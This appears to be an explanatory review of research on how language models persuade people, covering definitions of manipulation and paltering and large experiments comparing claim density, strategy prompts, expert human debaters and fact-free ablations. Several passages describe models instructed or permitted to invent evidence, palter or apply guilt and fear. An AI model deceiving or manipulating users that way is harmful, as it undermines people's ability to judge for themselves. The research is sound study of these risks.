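# Do manipulative tactics outperform honest, evidence-based persuasion by language models?

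## What counts as manipulation, and how persuasion by a model is measured

Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes or does by means that the person can, in principle, resist. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can do this in ordinary conversation. In experiments, a researcher gives the model a position to argue for, a person talks with it for some minutes, and on average the person's opinion moves towards that position. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Opinion shifted by an average of 9.4 points on a 0 to 100 scale across the conditions they tested.

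How models persuade people is harder to establish. A model might use true and relevant evidence, or it might lie, select facts misleadingly, exploit guilt or fear, or hide its goal. If models persuade mainly through evidence, a developer who forbids a model to lie gives up little persuasive power. But if they rely mainly on manipulation, honesty makes them less persuasive, which gives anyone who wants to persuade a motive to abandon it.

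### Definitions

Research on this subject uses "persuasion" in a narrow and a wide sense. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses the narrow sense, in which persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them. Simon adds that people easily confuse the two. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use the wide sense, which covers rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of both. Jones and Bergen (2024) also use the wide sense in their review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, partly because a model told to change someone's mind will probably mix rational persuasion with manipulation. The wide sense suits experiments better, since a shift on an opinion scale looks the same whichever method produced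 it.

El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion and manipulation as two ways to shape, reinforce or change a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rational persuasion uses "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence", while manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) builds on this account and adds that a rational persuader is open about its goals and leaves room for reflection, so it succeeds only if its evidence holds up to the other person's scrutiny. A model with a hidden aim is therefore not using rational persuasion, even if every sentence it produces is true.

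An appeal can be emotional without being manipulative. A smoker who learns the real risk of lung cancer may well feel afraid, and El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good deliberation takes relevant emotional information into account. An appeal becomes manipulative when the persuader stirs up a feeling that conflicts with the person's own judgement, or influences the person without their awareness.

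Deception is the special case of manipulation that instils false beliefs. Much manipulation works without them. For example, someone who gives money because a caller made them feel guilty may understand the facts perfectly. People can also deceive with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) uses the word paltering for the active use of truthful statements to create a misleading impression. It distinguishes paltering from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which passively leaves out relevant information. For example, a landlord who answers a prospective tenant's question about damp with "We repainted the bedroom in April" is paltering if the statement is true and the paint covers mould.

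These terms were developed to describe people. Definitions of lying usually require that the speaker disbelieves a statement and intends someone else to believe it, but it is disputed whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Jones and Bergen describe two ways around this problem. Researchers can count any output that is false or leads to false beliefs as deception, but this treats an accidental error the same as a deliberate lie. Alternatively, they can look at how a model's behaviour responds to instructions and rewards. Jones and Bergen call deception strategic when a model can produce true output when asked or rewarded for doing so, but deceives selectively when deception is advantageous.

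The second approach is easy to turn into an experiment. Researchers tell a model either that it may lie or invent evidence (the deception-permitted condition) or that it must persuade using only accurate claims (the truth-constrained condition). They can then compare the results without having to decide what, if anything, the model believes.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, the damage that a method of persuasion does to a person's autonomy and reasoning, from outcome harm, the damage that follows when the person acts on the new belief. Persuasion that relies on good reasons can still lead to outcome harm. For example, a parent may accept a sound case for a nutritious meal without any way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Manipulation, in their view, always involves process harm. This makes it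 a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that the harm counts against the act but other considerations may outweigh it. A lie that gets someone to quit smoking, for instance, involves process harm but has a good outcome.

A persuader can therefore be manipulative and fail. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that her friends would be ashamed of her if she refused to sign a petition, and she closes the window. The message was still an attempt to get round her judgement. Outcome harm, as Akbulut and colleagues define it, would have occurred only if she had changed her belief or behaviour and the change had gone against her interests.

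They therefore measure both propensity and efficacy. Propensity is the share of a model's replies that contain at least one manipulative cue, meaning a specific pressure tactic such as an appeal to guilt or a false sense of urgency. Efficacy is whether people changed their beliefs or took some action. They call it *persuasive* efficacy because honest arguments in the same conversation may have caused the change. In their experiments, more frequent cues did not reliably bring more success, so neither measure can replace the other.

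The distinction also matters in law. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers must also examine the process when they test a model before release, because the model's behaviour is what they can reliably observe at that stage.

### The standard experiment

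Most evidence on persuasion by models comes from experiments with the same basic design, and those of Hackenburg and colleagues are a large, typical example. The researchers recruited and paid participants through an online platform. Participants first passed a short writing test, read that they might talk with an AI model, and gave demographic details. The researchers assigned each person a political issue at random. The person rated their agreement with three statements about it, from 0 to 100, and explained their view in a text box.

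The researchers then randomly assigned people either to a control group, which had no persuasive conversation, or to a conversation with a model instructed to win them over to a set position. They also randomized which model people talked to, whether it received information about them, and which strategy prompt it followed (an instruction to use a particular approach, such as storytelling or citing evidence). Conversations ran from two to ten turns, averaging seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again, and the researchers explained the study to them.

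Hackenburg and colleagues, in the version they published in *Science*, define the persuasive effect as the difference in average final opinion between the treatment group and the control group:

persuasive effect = average final opinion (treatment) − average final opinion (control)

If people who talked with the model finish at an average of 62 and the control group finishes at 52, the effect is 10 percentage points. Suppose both groups had started at 50. The control group moved by 2 points without talking to the model, perhaps because answering the same question twice makes people reconsider, so crediting the model with the first group's full 12-point change would overstate its influence. Random assignment means the groups differ beforehand only by luck, and the researchers also adjust for starting opinions to make the estimate more precise.

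An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. It also describes only people who were paid to take part in the conversation. Dropout can inflate the average if the people a model fails to convince are more likely to leave. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants left after being assigned to a condition, depending on the experiment, and there was some evidence that the rate varied by condition. The researchers repeated their analyses assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results held.

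The choice of control group matters just as much when comparing studies. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards with one-sided arguments, so their comparison measures how much more persuasive a conversation is than reading such arguments. They also report odds ratios instead of points on a 0–100 scale. If 40 percent of card readers and 50 percent of those who talked with the model came to hold their view more strongly, the odds would be 0.67 and 1, and the odds ratio 1.5. That ratio can't easily be converted into a persuasive effect on the 0–100 scale. A ratio of 1 would mean only that the model did no better than the cards, which may have been quite persuasive.

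### Counting and checking the claims

To find out whether evidence or falsehood accompanies a shift in opinion, researchers need to know what the model told people. Hackenburg and colleagues had more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, too many to read, so they also used models for this step. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted 466,769 fact-checkable claims from 668,823 messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links to any sources it used. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. This threshold is generous, but they got substantively the same results using average scores on the full scale.

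Claim density, which the study calls "information density", is the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes per conversation. It includes both true and false claims, so a model can score very high even if many of its claims are false.

To validate the model's ratings, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages and rated the claims' accuracy. Their averaged judgements correlated with the model's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy, where 1 is the maximum. These correlations are high, but they show only that the people and the model rank messages similarly. They would not change if the model rated every message ten points too harshly. The researchers also chose messages spread evenly from few claims to many and from inaccurate to accurate, which is sensible for a test but tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample would. All 198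 messages came from a single version of GPT-4o, so the agreement may be weaker for other models' messages. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing conditions than for estimating the exact percentage of false claims in any one of them.

### Three comparisons

"Does manipulation work better than honest persuasion?" can mean at least three different things, and each needs its own experiment.

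- **Honesty against lying for the same position.** The position stays fixed, and only the permission to lie changes.
- **A true position against a false one.** What changes is whether the belief that the model promotes is correct. This works only where there is a fact of the matter, which excludes many political questions: "taxes should rise" is neither true nor false in the way that "vaccines cause autism" is false.
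- **Facts against emotional or social tactics.** The model either supplies claims and evidence or leans on feelings, relationships and what other people think.

An invented case shows how far the answers can diverge. Laboratory tests confirm that a town's tap water is safe. Researchers give a model different instructions and have it argue to some residents that the water is safe and to others that it is dangerous. They then measure how far each group moves towards the position the model argued for.

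| Position | Instructions to the model | Invented effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Water is safe (true) | Use accurate facts only | 10 |
| Water is safe (true) | Use facts, may invent them | 10 |
| Water is safe (true) | Use guilt and social pressure | 4 |
| Water is dangerous (false) | Use accurate facts only | 3 |
| Water is dangerous (false) | Use facts, may invent them | 9 |
| Water is dangerous (false) | Use fear | 7 |

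Permission to lie adds nothing when the model argues for the true position, because the experiment already supplies all the evidence it could want. For the false position, the same permission raises persuasion from 3 points to 9. A researcher who tested only the true position might therefore conclude that lying does not help. One who let the model invent facts for both positions would measure 10 points for the true position and 9 for the false one, and conclude that truth confers almost no advantage, although the gap is 10 to 3 when the model uses only accurate facts.

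The contrast between facts and emotion is the easiest to misread. Facts beat pressure and fear for both positions in the table, but the 9 points for "dangerous" came from a model that was free to invent facts. Finding that factual argument outperforms emotional appeal doesn't establish that the facts were true, so it can't by itself show that honesty outperforms manipulation.

### Where the line is contested

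The definitions work well for a fabricated statistic or a guilt trip, but less well for a large number of factual statements on one side of a question, which is what language models produce most readily. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. Jones and Bergen write that there may be "no bright line" in some cases, and give the selective use of facts as an example.

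It is unclear whether a flood of true facts counts as manipulation. Someone who gets twenty claims in a nine-minute conversation has less than half a minute for each, including the time it takes to read and reply. If rational persuasion requires that evidence withstand scrutiny, this may not qualify, because the person probably scrutinized little of it and may be responding to an impression of expertise. El-Sayed and colleagues similarly class technical language that the listener cannot follow as "manipulation masked as rational persuasion". However, the listener can challenge a claim, look it up later or ask somebody else, which they cannot do with an influence they never notice. People also accept a doctor's facts without checking them, and few would call that manipulation.

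Commentators are similarly divided. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford welcomes the finding that models persuade best with facts and evidence. He takes seriously the worry about an arms race in which every side uses, misrepresents or invents facts to suit itself, but he does not expect facts to lose all their value. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain is less enthusiastic, saying the systems are effective because they "generate dense streams of information, regardless of its truthfulness". On that reading, the systems persuade through neither emotional manipulation nor evidence in the ordinary sense.

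One-sided selection of evidence is the harder problem. Every advocate does it, and a debate between two advocates can still inform an audience well, but a private conversation with a chatbot has no opposing speaker. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways to alter the setting in which a person chooses. They rate this group of mechanisms as an intermediate risk of harm, below deception and above personalisation. They consider altering the setting manipulative when it exploits cognitive biases to conceal the most relevant information or distract from it. This test is usable, but someone has to decide which information was most relevant.

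Fact-checking individual claims cannot settle whether a message is manipulative. In the invented town, a model could argue that the water is dangerous by correctly reporting that the laboratory found lead in it, while omitting that the amount was a fiftieth of the legal limit. The claim about lead would score close to 100 for accuracy. *Believe Me*, a newsletter essay on news and AI, raises the same worry about journalism, that a fact-checker can debunk a fabrication but has nothing to correct in an article that misleads only by omission. Models in these experiments are instructed to argue for one side, so even a truth-constrained model has a reason to choose facts selectively, and it can palter without breaking its rule.

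## The number of factual claims as the strongest predictor of persuasion

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's opinions moved better than anything else the researchers varied or measured. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, and information about the listener helped a little. But models were generally most persuasive under the conditions that led them to make the most claims, whether or not the claims were true. In 2026, some of the same researchers found a similar pattern when they compared models with human experts.

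### Eight strategies

The 76,977 responses in the 2025 experiments came from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. They talked with 19 models, ranging from Qwen1.5-0.5B, a very small open model, to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most capable in May 2025. The models argued for 707 political positions, for example that British police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public, or that the country should reach net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Most people in the control group also chatted with a model, but about subjects such as cats, dogs or office work, so the persuasive effect doesn't include the effect of simply having a friendly chat with a model.

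Each persuading model received one of eight strategy prompts at random. The effects in the table below are averages over all three experiments, measured against a prompt that suggested no strategy. The claim counts come from the third experiment, which used the newest models.

| Strategy prompt | Instruction to the model | Effect compared with plain prompt (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
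| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Argue like a professional advocate and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Plain | Be as persuasive as you can | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell a moving story about someone | −0.02 | 6.9 |
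| Moral reframing | Tie the position to the listener's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen first, argue later | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Models with the information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points relative to the control group, 27 percent more than the 8.34 points for models with the plain prompt. Social norms and storytelling made no detectable difference overall. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than giving the model no strategy.

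Moral reframing means finding out which values a person holds, such as fairness, care or loyalty, and presenting the position as a way to honour them. A model arguing for a carbon tax might tell a patriotic listener that it would end the country's dependence on foreign gas. In deep canvassing, a technique from door-to-door campaigning, the canvasser asks open questions, repeats back what the person has said, and offers arguments only after understanding their view. Both techniques come from research on persuasion between people, and some of that research found lasting changes in attitude.

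These strategies may have done badly because conversations averaged seven turns, and a model that uses three to ask questions has only four left to make its case. People may also find a machine's sympathy less convincing than a person's, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest. They stress that their results apply to these strategies as language models carry them out, and don't show that the strategies are weak in general. The models seem to have followed their instructions. When GPT-4o graded 1,000 conversations, it gave the highest score in each group to the strategy the researchers had assigned, but nobody checked those grades against human judgement.

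The storytelling instruction was to describe someone the model had recently spoken to online, with specific, emotional details. A model given that instruction will probably invent the person, which is deception by most definitions. Yet on average, models told to use stories were no more persuasive than models given the plain prompt.

### Information about the listener

Many people have worried that models would persuade by tailoring their arguments to each person. This concern goes back at least to claims by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica about targeting voters in 2016. Hackenburg and colleagues tested tailoring in three ways. They gave some models the person's initial rating and written explanation of it. They trained others on conversations that included nine further details, such as age, party, education and trust in AI. They also used a second model, called a reward model, to choose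 among candidate replies by predicting how much each would change the person's opinion. They gave this model the same personal details.

Personalisation added 0.43 points, pooled over all three methods, with a 95 percent interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.22 to 0.64. This effect is real and could matter across millions of conversations, but it is less than a fifth of what the information prompt added. A campaign that knew nothing about its audience would gain far more by telling its model to cite evidence than by buying personal data for the model to use.

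### From prompts to claims

The ranking suggests that models persuade people mainly through facts, but it compares only eight instructions. To examine the connection directly, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the average number of claims that models made per conversation and the average opinion that people held at the end, for each prompt in each round of conversations. The three experiments contained four rounds, which gave 32 pairs of averages. The researchers then estimated how the two averages were related, allowing for differences between rounds and for the uncertainty in each average.

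The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship could be anything from very weak to nearly perfect. (The July 2025 preprint gave 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.) The slope is more certain. Each additional claim went with 0.30 points more persuasion, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.38, so it is fairly clear that prompts which produced more claims also produced more persuasion.

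The slope is an average over all the prompts, so it may not accurately predict the difference between any two of them. In the third experiment, models with the information prompt made 17.5 more claims per conversation than models with the plain prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, they should have been 5.2 points more persuasive, but the actual difference was 2.8 points. Either additional claims add less persuasion once a conversation already contains many, or models with the plain prompt were doing something persuasive that the number of claims doesn't measure.

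The social norms prompt is a clearer exception. In the same experiment, models given it made nearly three times as many claims as models given the plain prompt, but moved opinion 0.9 points less. This is probably because a claim like "Two thirds of people in your region support this" can be fact-checked, so it is counted, but it gives no reason to think that the policy would work. Another exception came in the first round of conversations, when models given the debate prompt were slightly more persuasive than models given the information prompt, despite making about three fewer claims.

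The count might also be unreliable, since GPT-4o produced it and could have mistaken a factual-sounding style for factual claims. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis using how strongly people agreed that they had "learned a lot" from the conversation. The correlation was higher, at 0.90, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.00, so a simple counting error is unlikely to explain the result. But people gave these ratings after the conversation, and someone who has just changed their mind may well conclude that they learned something.

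The researchers also predicted the average number of claims for every combination of model, training method, prompt and personalisation. This prediction explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between these conditions. For models that had already been through their developers' own final training, such as GPT-4o and Grok-3, it explained 75 percent. These percentages describe differences between average effects, so two people may still react in opposite ways to the same claims.

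Comparisons between individual models show how strong the pattern is and where it fails. The third experiment used two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers believed they were the same size, but OpenAI had trained them differently in the final stage.

| Model, with the information prompt | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 15.5 |
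| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 27.8 | 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 11.8 |

The newer GPT-4o made more than twice as many claims as the older one and was five points more persuasive. But Grok-3 made the most claims of the four models and was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5. Grok-3's claims were also the least accurate. A developer therefore could not choose the most persuasive model just by counting claims.

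The number of claims seems to explain only a small part of what models gain from being trained to persuade. When a reward model picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, open models such as Llama became 2.32 points more persuasive and made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At the average slope between claims and persuasion, those extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points. The reward model was presumably choosing replies that were better in other ways too, perhaps because they answered the person's objection or put the strongest point first.

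Newer models may make more claims without any special training. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on telling people about a chatbot's persuasive aim, gave a more recent model a persuasion prompt from the 2025 experiments. The model made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments. But the 0.70 figure is an average over all eight prompts, so part of the increase may come from the choice of prompt.

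### What random assignment establishes

Because the researchers assigned prompts at random, their results support the conclusion that giving a model the information prompt instead of the plain prompt makes it more persuasive and leads it to make more factual claims. Random assignment of prompts doesn't establish that the additional claims caused the additional persuasion.

A medical trial has the same limitation. Suppose doctors randomly assign patients to an exercise programme, and those patients end up with lower blood pressure and weight. The trial shows that the programme lowers blood pressure, but not that weight loss is the reason, because exercise also strengthens the heart and may improve sleep.

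The researchers randomised the instruction and then counted the claims that followed. But a prompt that calls for facts and evidence changes much besides the number of claims. The model may also write longer messages, sound more like an expert, use more numbers, ask fewer questions or stay closer to the subject. Any of these could raise persuasion and make the number of claims look effective.

Comparing prompts is still much better than comparing individual conversations. A curious person who keeps asking questions will receive more claims, and may also be more open to changing their mind. If we compared conversations, that person's openness would look like an effect of the claims. Averaging over everyone who received the same prompt largely removes this problem, because random assignment spreads curious people evenly among the prompts.

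Stronger evidence requires varying the factual content while changing as little else as possible. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, shows that length and factual content can vary independently. A model told to be concise wrote 52 percent fewer words than usual but made only about a third fewer claims. A model told to avoid facts wrote more words than the concise one but made far fewer claims.

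### Models against expert humans

If factual claims persuade because of how people process arguments, they should also persuade when a human makes them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models against people with strong reasons to do well. Three of their four experiments concerned political opinions. Participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with either a model or a human persuader, and the researchers did not tell them which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all received the information prompt that had worked best in 2025.

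The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to champion debaters. All effects in the table are relative to people who had a non-political chat with a model.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation or experience | Their effect (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
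| Selected laypeople | 87 | Best performers among 1,154 tournament entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues by vote, earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did against the models, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments, none had an estimated effect above the models' average.

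The coaching let the debaters talk with the model that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the model would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. On the estimates the researchers used to compare debaters with models, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 points after it.

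The models' lead in the contest does not seem to be explained by the humans choosing the wrong strategy. In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, values or listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by information, and the models' lead over them was 6.0 points. This also suggests that moral reframing and deep canvassing did not do poorly in 2025 simply because models, rather than humans, were using them. The evidence is weaker than that from the strategy prompts, because the human persuaders chose their own approach.

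A confident tone doesn't explain the models' advantage over the human persuaders either. The models hedged less, but they also used fewer intensifiers (words that stress certainty or degree), and adjusting for both did not reduce their advantage.

### Slowing the model down

Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in less than a second. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore delayed some models' replies by about 92 seconds each and adjusted those models' instructions daily until the average reply length came close to the debaters'. The final average was 55 words.

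Throttling cut the models' claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and reduced their persuasive effect by 4.2 points. Their estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Conversations with the throttled and unrestricted models had almost the same number of turns, so the drop in persuasion did not come from people leaving early.

Participants' ratings suggest that throttling made the models less informative without making them cold or awkward, which fits an explanation of persuasion based on information. Throttling lowered ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned by about 11.8 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by only 6 to 7 points, and people found the throttled models more humanlike.

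This is a stronger test than the comparison of prompts because the throttled and unrestricted models used the same strategy. But the researchers changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the effect of the claims cannot be isolated. A long reply that appears instantly might impress people whatever it contains, or give them less chance to form an objection.

The researchers compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with models. The average number of claims in a group accounted for 89 percent of the variation in its average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The fit was about equally good for human persuaders alone and for models alone. When only accurate claims were counted, R² fell to 0.75. In a separate analysis that included both the number of claims and the number of words, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion.

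The researchers measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the number from 5 to 10 should add about as much persuasion as doubling it from 20 to 40. Over a wide range, this is more plausible than the constant 0.30 points per claim in the 2025 analysis, because nobody's opinion can keep shifting in proportion to the number of facts they hear.

The R² of 0.89 describes only 13 averages, and averaging hides most of the differences between conversations, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. No one assigned human persuaders to make more or fewer claims, and although champion debaters make more claims than random laypeople, they probably also choose better arguments and answer objections more skilfully.

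The comparison with the coached debaters also suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. Coaching raised the debaters' output by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies that they then made between four and five. The throttled models made about 12 but were no more persuasive. The debaters apparently persuaded people more with each claim, or persuaded them partly by other means. The researchers' own regression provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. With the throttled models included, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than models that made the same number of claims, although the interval, from −0.1 to 3.0, just includes zero.

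### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why people who hear more claims change their minds more, but say they cannot distinguish between them with their data. Suppose a model gives Maria twenty reasons to make her city's buses free, and she comes to support the idea.

**The effects of the claims may add up.** Maria, for example, might hear that free buses would reduce traffic, that collecting fares is expensive, and that another city gained passengers after a similar change. Each claim makes her slightly more supportive of free buses. If she later discovers that the claim about traffic was wrong, she can discount it and still be persuaded by the other two.

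**More claims may make it more likely that at least one persuades the reader.** Suppose a model gives Maria, whose son has asthma, twenty claims, and only the one about air pollution near schools persuades her. The model had no advance information about which claim that would be. If each claim has an independent one in ten chance of persuading her, the chance that at least one of *n* claims does is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 34 percent for 4 claims, 72 percent for 12 and 98 percent for 37.

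**People may take the number of claims itself as a sign that a position is strong.** Maria follows few of the details, but she thinks a position with twenty arguments behind it must be good. An hour later, she can't repeat any of them. She would have been just as impressed if the model had replaced half of its claims with irrelevant ones.

The shape of the relationship doesn't show which of the three explanations is right, because all of them predict diminishing returns. If claims persuade by adding up, they will begin to overlap. If more claims raise the chance of finding the right argument, that chance levels off as it approaches 100 percent. And if the number of claims is itself impressive, a person impressed by thirty will hardly notice ten more.

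The difference matters because rational persuasion works through reasons that a person can inspect and reject. If the claims persuade Maria through their combined weight, she inspects them and gives each some weight. If a single claim persuades her, she inspects at least that one, and her new opinion depends on it. In both cases, showing her that the relevant claims are false gives her a reason to change her mind back. If she responds only to the number of claims, refuting any particular one would make no difference, because she never relied on it.

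When a careful colleague gives ten independent reasons for a decision, the number is some evidence that the decision is sound, because ten good reasons are hard to find for a bad decision. The number of claims a language model makes is very weak evidence that its position is right, because a model can produce dozens of plausible claims for almost any position within seconds. In the 2025 experiments, models argued for both left-leaning and right-leaning positions.

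The other two explanations fit rational persuasion only if the claims are accurate and relevant, and Maria does not count the same evidence twice when several claims come from one study. The argument that persuades her may also be the one that frightens her most, which is not necessarily the best one.

Some evidence suggests that the number of claims alone does not explain persuasiveness. In the third experiment of 2025, models with the social norms prompt made about as many claims as models with the debate prompt, but were two points less persuasive. If people responded only to the number of claims, the two should have done about equally well. Grok-3's result is hard to explain by number alone for the same reason. Although opinions that people form without much scrutiny tend to fade faster, the models' effect in the 2026 experiments did not fade faster than that of human persuaders.

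Less reassuringly, accurate and inaccurate claims had about equally strong associations with persuasion in 2026. This would be expected if people were responding to the number of claims, but also if they weighed every claim carefully and couldn't tell during the conversation which ones were false. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could keep the number of claims fixed and replace some of the relevant ones with true but irrelevant facts. If opinions moved just as far, the number of claims would account for most of the persuasive effect.

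## What happens when the facts are taken away

If factual claims are what persuade people, a model that can't use them should be much less persuasive. Researchers can test this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a treatment to see whether the effect remains. They have done this most thoroughly with a treatment from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell substantially, and the drop persisted two months later. According to many earlier accounts of conspiracy belief, no short intervention could do this, least of all one that simply presented counterevidence.

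Nobody knew what had persuaded people. The model supplied evidence, but it was also polite and fluent, it gave long answers, and the researchers had introduced it as neutral.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, the same three researchers report two experiments with 2,193 adults in the United States. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A model condensed each description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only people who had actually described a conspiracy theory and rated the statement at 50 or above. Their initial ratings averaged just over 80. They then chatted with GPT-4 in the first experiment or GPT-5.2 in the second, and rated the statement again.

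| Experiment | Condition | What the researchers did | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | Had the model argue against the belief with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| 1 | Just the facts | Told the model to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Concise | Told the model to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| 1 | Debate | Presented the exchange to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
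| 1 | Disclosed aim | Told participants that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | No facts | Told the model to persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Baseline | Same as in experiment 1 | 14.6 |
| 2 | Single message | Replaced the conversation with one message tailored to the person | 11.8 |
| 2 | Control | Had people chat about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

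Two further conditions in the first experiment changed how the researchers measured belief, and the drop was about as large as usual in both.

Only the no-facts condition was clearly worse than the baseline, by an estimated 7.2 points (95 percent interval 2.8 to 11.4). Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5 percent ended below it in the baseline condition, compared with 5.7 percent in the no-facts condition.

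The first experiment had no control group, so the table shows changes within each group rather than persuasive effects. This hardly matters for the baseline, but it does for the no-facts condition. If belief in the first experiment would have fallen by 1.4 points anyway, as it did in the second experiment's control group, the fact-free conversation lowered it by only about 2.4 points, a quarter of what the baseline conversation achieved.

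The table might make the results for the other conditions look more conclusive than they are. With around 130 people in each, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 to 7 points from the baseline, which is more than half of the baseline effect. Disclosing the model's aim could easily have reduced the effect by two or three points without being detected. The estimate for the single message is more precise because its group was larger. It kept an estimated 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation, with an interval from 58 to 101 percent. These results rule out politeness, apparent neutrality or back-and-forth conversation as the source of most of the effect, but any of them may contribute a little.

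Trust in the source is one such contributor. Across three pooled experiments, the effect grew by 2.1 points for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. Even people with low trust moved by 10.7 points more than the control group. Suspecting that a model is biased may make people harder to persuade than knowing that it is meant to persuade them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued for the consensus view of academic economists and was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased.

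### Stories in place of evidence

The researchers had GPT-4o rate the first message of each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies, which they grouped into five families. Compared with the baseline, the no-facts model scored 1.9 standard deviations lower on factual and reasoned rebuttal, 1.8 higher on stories, metaphors and examples, and 0.6 higher on appeals to harm and empathy. In 91 percent of its first messages, it acknowledged the feelings behind the belief and asked the person to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. It made 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 for models in the other conditions.

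This makes the comparison a fairly direct test of evidence against emotional rhetoric. The model and the aim were the same, participants were randomly assigned to a version, and the version with evidence outperformed the other by 7 points. In the just-the-facts condition, which was nearly the reverse, the model kept nearly all of its evidence but made much less effort to build rapport (1.4 standard deviations less), and belief fell as far as in the baseline.

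Differences between individual conversations fit the same explanation. Belief fell by 4.9 points more for each additional standard deviation of factual rebuttal, and by 3.2 points more for each additional standard deviation of references to sources and experts. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had almost no association with the change in belief. These differences were not randomised, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison between conditions.

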